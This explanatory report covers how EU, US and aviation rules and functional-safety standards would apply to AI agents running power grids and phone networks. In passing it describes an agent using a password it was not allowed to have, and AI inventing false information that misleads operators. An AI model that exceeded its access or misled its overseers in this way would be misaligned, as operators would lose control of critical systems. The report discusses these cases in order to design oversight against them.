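The AI Act puts its most detailed duties on "high-risk" systems. Its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. An agent on a power grid is therefore high-risk only if it is intended as a safety component.

The EU changed its definition of "safety component" in July 2026. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used solely for non-safety aspects of automation, optimisation or efficiency doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the failure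 criterion can cover systems that seem to have nothing to do with safety.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May before the final wording, are narrower. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. The company using it must also be one that its government has designated as a "critical entity" under a separate directive, so the same agent at a company without that designation falls outside this category.

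| Infrastructure | High-risk in the draft | Not high-risk in the draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digital | Controlling fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Managing trouble tickets, optimising a network, predicting its load |
| Roads | Adjusting traffic lights in response to traffic | Analysing traffic without directly changing how it is managed |
| Water and gas | Sensing pressure in a water system | Predicting pipeline maintenance where separate safety systems keep working |
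| Electricity | Detecting anomalies in critical functions such as grid stability or shutdown | Forecasting demand |

In several of the European Commission's draft examples, whether software is high-risk depends on whether it can act. The draft doesn't count a tool that warns a grid control centre of a likely outage as high-risk, because an operator decides whether to switch loads and a false warning doesn't cause an outage. By that reasoning, an agent that switched the loads itself might be high-risk. But the draft isn't consistent. It counts one anomaly detector for power grids as high-risk although the detector only supports decisions, and excludes a very similar one because a person checks its findings.

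It is unclear how the Act would treat an agent that repairs a mobile network. Under the draft, network optimisation and ticket handling count as ways to improve service, which suggests that the agent isn't high-risk. However, an outage like KDDI's, which hindered emergency calls, would endanger people's health. Under the July wording, an agent that caused such an outage could count as a safety component even if no equipment was damaged. The guidelines won't be binding, but the law firm Jones Day expects the authorities to use them as a benchmark (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026). An operator that carries emergency calls therefore can't safely assume that its agent is exempt.

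### Oversight and accuracy under Articles 14 and 15

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on its output), override or reverse its output, and stop it. The amount of oversight depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the context in which it is used.

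Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a person to approve each change to infrastructure, so unsupervised execution can be lawful. Google's "red button" is the kind of stop control the article describes. Effective oversight would be harder to show for an agent that changes routes in the core of a phone network, because stopping the agent might not end an outage it had already caused.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. The provider must include the system's accuracy and the method of measuring it in the instructions for use. The Act doesn't define "appropriate", so a provider could declare 95 percent accuracy, or 80 percent, and argue that it was enough for the intended use.

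The duty to declare a metric is still useful, because a supplier that advertised 95 percent accuracy would have to explain whether that meant diagnoses or completed repairs. The robustness requirement matters more for a network agent, since Article 15 lists backups and fail-safe plans as ways to meet it. More precise figures could eventually come from the technical standards that support the Act, but they are late, which is one reason the EU postponed the high-risk duties.

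### The new dates

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The July regulation did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 15, but it postponed the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

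Systems already in service when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The exemption covers a type of system rather than a single installation, so a supplier that lawfully installed one agent in November 2027 could install identical ones at a thousand more sites in 2028 without meeting the new requirements.

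Replacing the language model might end the exemption. The European Parliament and Council don't say whether this counts as a significant change in design, but there is a strong argument that it does, because a new model can alter everything the agent does. Providers retire old models quickly, so the exemption may not protect many agents for long.

### CISA's advice on language models

The most direct official advice on language models in infrastructure comes from nine cybersecurity agencies in seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart. Their *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers the computers that monitor or control physical equipment such as valves and circuit breakers, known as operational technology. The guide says that AI such as language models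 "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems, because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible but false information that misleads the people in charge.

"Safety" here means physical safety. The advice would apply to a model that decides whether a boiler may keep running, but not to one that decides when to restart a billing server. It also wouldn't cover much of a phone network, because core routers move data rather than control machinery, even though people can die if emergency calls fail.

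For decisions that don't concern safety, the agencies advise companies to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also prefer designs in which the control network sends data out and the AI has no permanent access to that network. A company could follow this advice by having a model read exported sensor data and recommend maintenance, but not by giving an agent a standing login to a substation's controllers.

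CISA and its partners tell companies to set performance and safety thresholds below which a system reverts to conventional automation, but they don't suggest figures. Their fictional example is a tool that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. It must reduce downtime by 25 percent and maintenance costs by 15 percent, and its data may use no more than 80 percent of the network's bandwidth. False alarms must be rare, and alerts must give operators enough context to act without becoming fatigued, but the example doesn't set a maximum false alarm rate.

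Laws and safety standards do advise operators to compare false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose one generator check in 1,000 comes before a real failure, and the tool catches every failure but also raises a false alarm on 1 percent of healthy checks. The tool is 99 percent accurate but raises about ten false alarms for every real failure. That could be acceptable or make the tool useless, depending on how much each inspection costs.

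The advice is voluntary, so it does not legally prohibit a company from letting a language model make safety decisions, though some laws may still apply.

### Grid and aviation regulators

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the companies that run the high-voltage grid in the United States and much of Canada. One standard requires them to staff their real-time control desks with people who hold a NERC certificate. Others require operators to assess the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes and to restore the balance of supply and demand within 15 minutes of losing a large power plant. NERC doesn't appear to have set a minimum accuracy for AI.

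The staffing rule requires people in the control room but doesn't require them to approve every action. Conventional software already adjusts generators every few seconds. A grid company might argue that a model could do similar work, but the company would still have to meet the 15-minute limit. If the model spent ten minutes on the wrong remedy, the staff would have five minutes left to find the right one.

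The EU's AI Act applies to aviation mostly through the sector's own rules. The European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published machine learning guidance for AI that assists people (level 1) or works in a team with them (level 2), but not for more autonomous systems (level 3). Under this guidance, applicants choose performance measures for their system and connect them to a safety assessment, rather than all having to meet the same accuracy requirement.

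The limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours would apply to an aircraft function whether or not it used AI. Daniels and Tudor report that EASA also won't accept a careful development process as the only defence against a shared design error that could disable all of an aircraft's flight controls. A phone company that applied the same principle to its core network would need a way to restore service that didn't depend on the model, however well the model had performed in tests.

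### What functional-safety standards ask for

IEC 61508 requires engineers to write down the software's safety requirements, trace each one through the design and tests, control later changes, and have someone independent assess the result. Showing that the software fails rarely enough for a given safety integrity level (SIL) is not sufficient. The standard's recommendations for development techniques also depend on the SIL. Daniels and Tudor note that it recommends statistical testing, most strongly for validating software at SIL 4, but that its table of failure-free trials is advisory.

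At SIL 2 and above, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults and against dynamic reconfiguration, in which software rearranges a system while it is running. Together, these two techniques come close to describing a network repair agent. This advice was written long before today's language models. A company may still use either technique if it justifies the choice and the assessor agrees.

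Traceability is a more basic obstacle. In ordinary software, an engineer can point to the lines of code that prevent both routers of a pair from restarting at once, but nobody can find the equivalent in a language model's weights. The engineer can put the rule in a separate program and trace it there, but that doesn't make the model itself compliant.

*ISO/IEC TR 5469*, a technical report from 2024, considers how a company uses AI and how well engineers can verify it. For verification, it has three classes:

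- Class I: engineers can apply existing safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards aren't enough, but other known methods can fill the gaps.
- Class III: no known set of methods is sufficient.

A language model that chooses repairs freely would probably belong in class III today, though a narrower task might be easier to verify.

The report also distinguishes AI that makes decisions inside a safety function from AI that is outside the function but can still affect it. For example, an agent might adjust a boiler's pressure but have no control over its emergency valve. The agent's mistakes can still make the plant much less safe by causing the valve to be needed more often. A valve that fails once in every 100 times it is needed will fail about once in a thousand years if it is needed once a decade, but about once in eight years if the agent's mistakes cause it to be needed every month.

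One remedy in the report is to have conventional software supervise the AI, keeping it within safe limits or switching to a backup. Engineers can build this supervisor to the IEC 61508 standard, so the safety claim depends on the supervisor rather than the model. The model's accuracy still affects how often the supervisor intervenes.

*ISO/IEC TS 22440* succeeds a technical report, which could only provide information. As a technical specification, it can contain requirements for an assessor to check, and it has separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. This should make it easier to judge whether a company has done the necessary work, but verifying a language model would still be difficult.

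### A safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. It divides that claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Pan and colleagues propose a similar argument for AI, called a reliability case. It includes a definition of failure, the conditions in which the claim holds, and a list of events that make the evidence out of date.

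They want the definition of failure to include unacceptable conduct as well as wrong results. By this definition, an agent that repaired a fault by using a password it wasn't supposed to have would have failed. They advise engineers to specify an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, but to restrict its access as if they didn't trust it.

Suppose a mobile operator wants an agent to reset failed base stations without approval. The main claim might be that the agent won't cause a regional outage. A simplified safety case could contain these supporting claims:

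| Claim | Evidence | When to test again |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent can't reset more than five sites an hour | Attempts to get around the limit | The access software changes |
| It chooses the right site at least 99 percent of the time | 299 trials without an error | The model, instructions or tools change |
| A wrong reset interrupts one site for at most ten minutes | Tests on each type of equipment | The operator installs new equipment |
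| Staff can stop the agent within 15 minutes | Unannounced drills | Staffing or monitoring changes |

If the case's first and third claims are true, even an agent that was wrong every time could interrupt only five sites an hour, for ten minutes each. The main claim therefore depends much more on the access limit than on the 99 percent figure. An assessor should spend most of their time trying to break that limit, and should also check whether five neighbouring sites could include the only coverage for a hospital.

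### A fixed number or a reasoned case

With a numerical limit, companies know what they have to achieve, and a regulator can check afterwards whether they achieved it. For example, a grid that takes 25 minutes to recover its balance has clearly missed a 15-minute limit. Numbers also make it easier to treat companies equally, and a small operator may find it cheaper to measure an error rate than to prepare a long safety argument.

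An operator can meet a fixed accuracy threshold without improving the agent, by adding easy cases to the test. Suppose an agent gets 98 percent of 900 easy faults right and 60 percent of 100 hard ones, for an overall accuracy of 94.2 percent. If the operator adds 400 more easy faults, the score rises to 95.3 percent. The agent would now pass a 95 percent threshold, although it gets 40 percent of the hard faults wrong. A regulator could prevent this by fixing the test set, but then developers could tune their agents to it, and a test designed for a national network might not suit a rural one.

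A safety case makes it harder to hide poor performance on hard faults, because the assessor can ask about those faults separately. It also lets an operator justify a less accurate agent where mistakes do little harm, and requires stronger evidence where they could do a lot. But the operator writes the argument and chooses the evidence, so the regulator needs people with enough time and expertise to find what is missing.

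Safety cases can fail badly. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe and had missed serious dangers. Companies could make the same mistake with an agent that has worked well for years, treating its safety case as paperwork to justify a decision they have already made.

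A regulator can both limit the harm that outages cause and require a safety case, in which the operator shows how it will stay within the limit. For a phone network, the limit could apply to the number of people who lose access to emergency calls, multiplied by how long they are cut off. Adding easy faults to a test wouldn't help an operator meet that limit, and the regulator could check compliance after any outage. For the rarest and worst outages, though, the regulator would have to judge the safety case beforehand, because it couldn't count those outages until they had already done harm.
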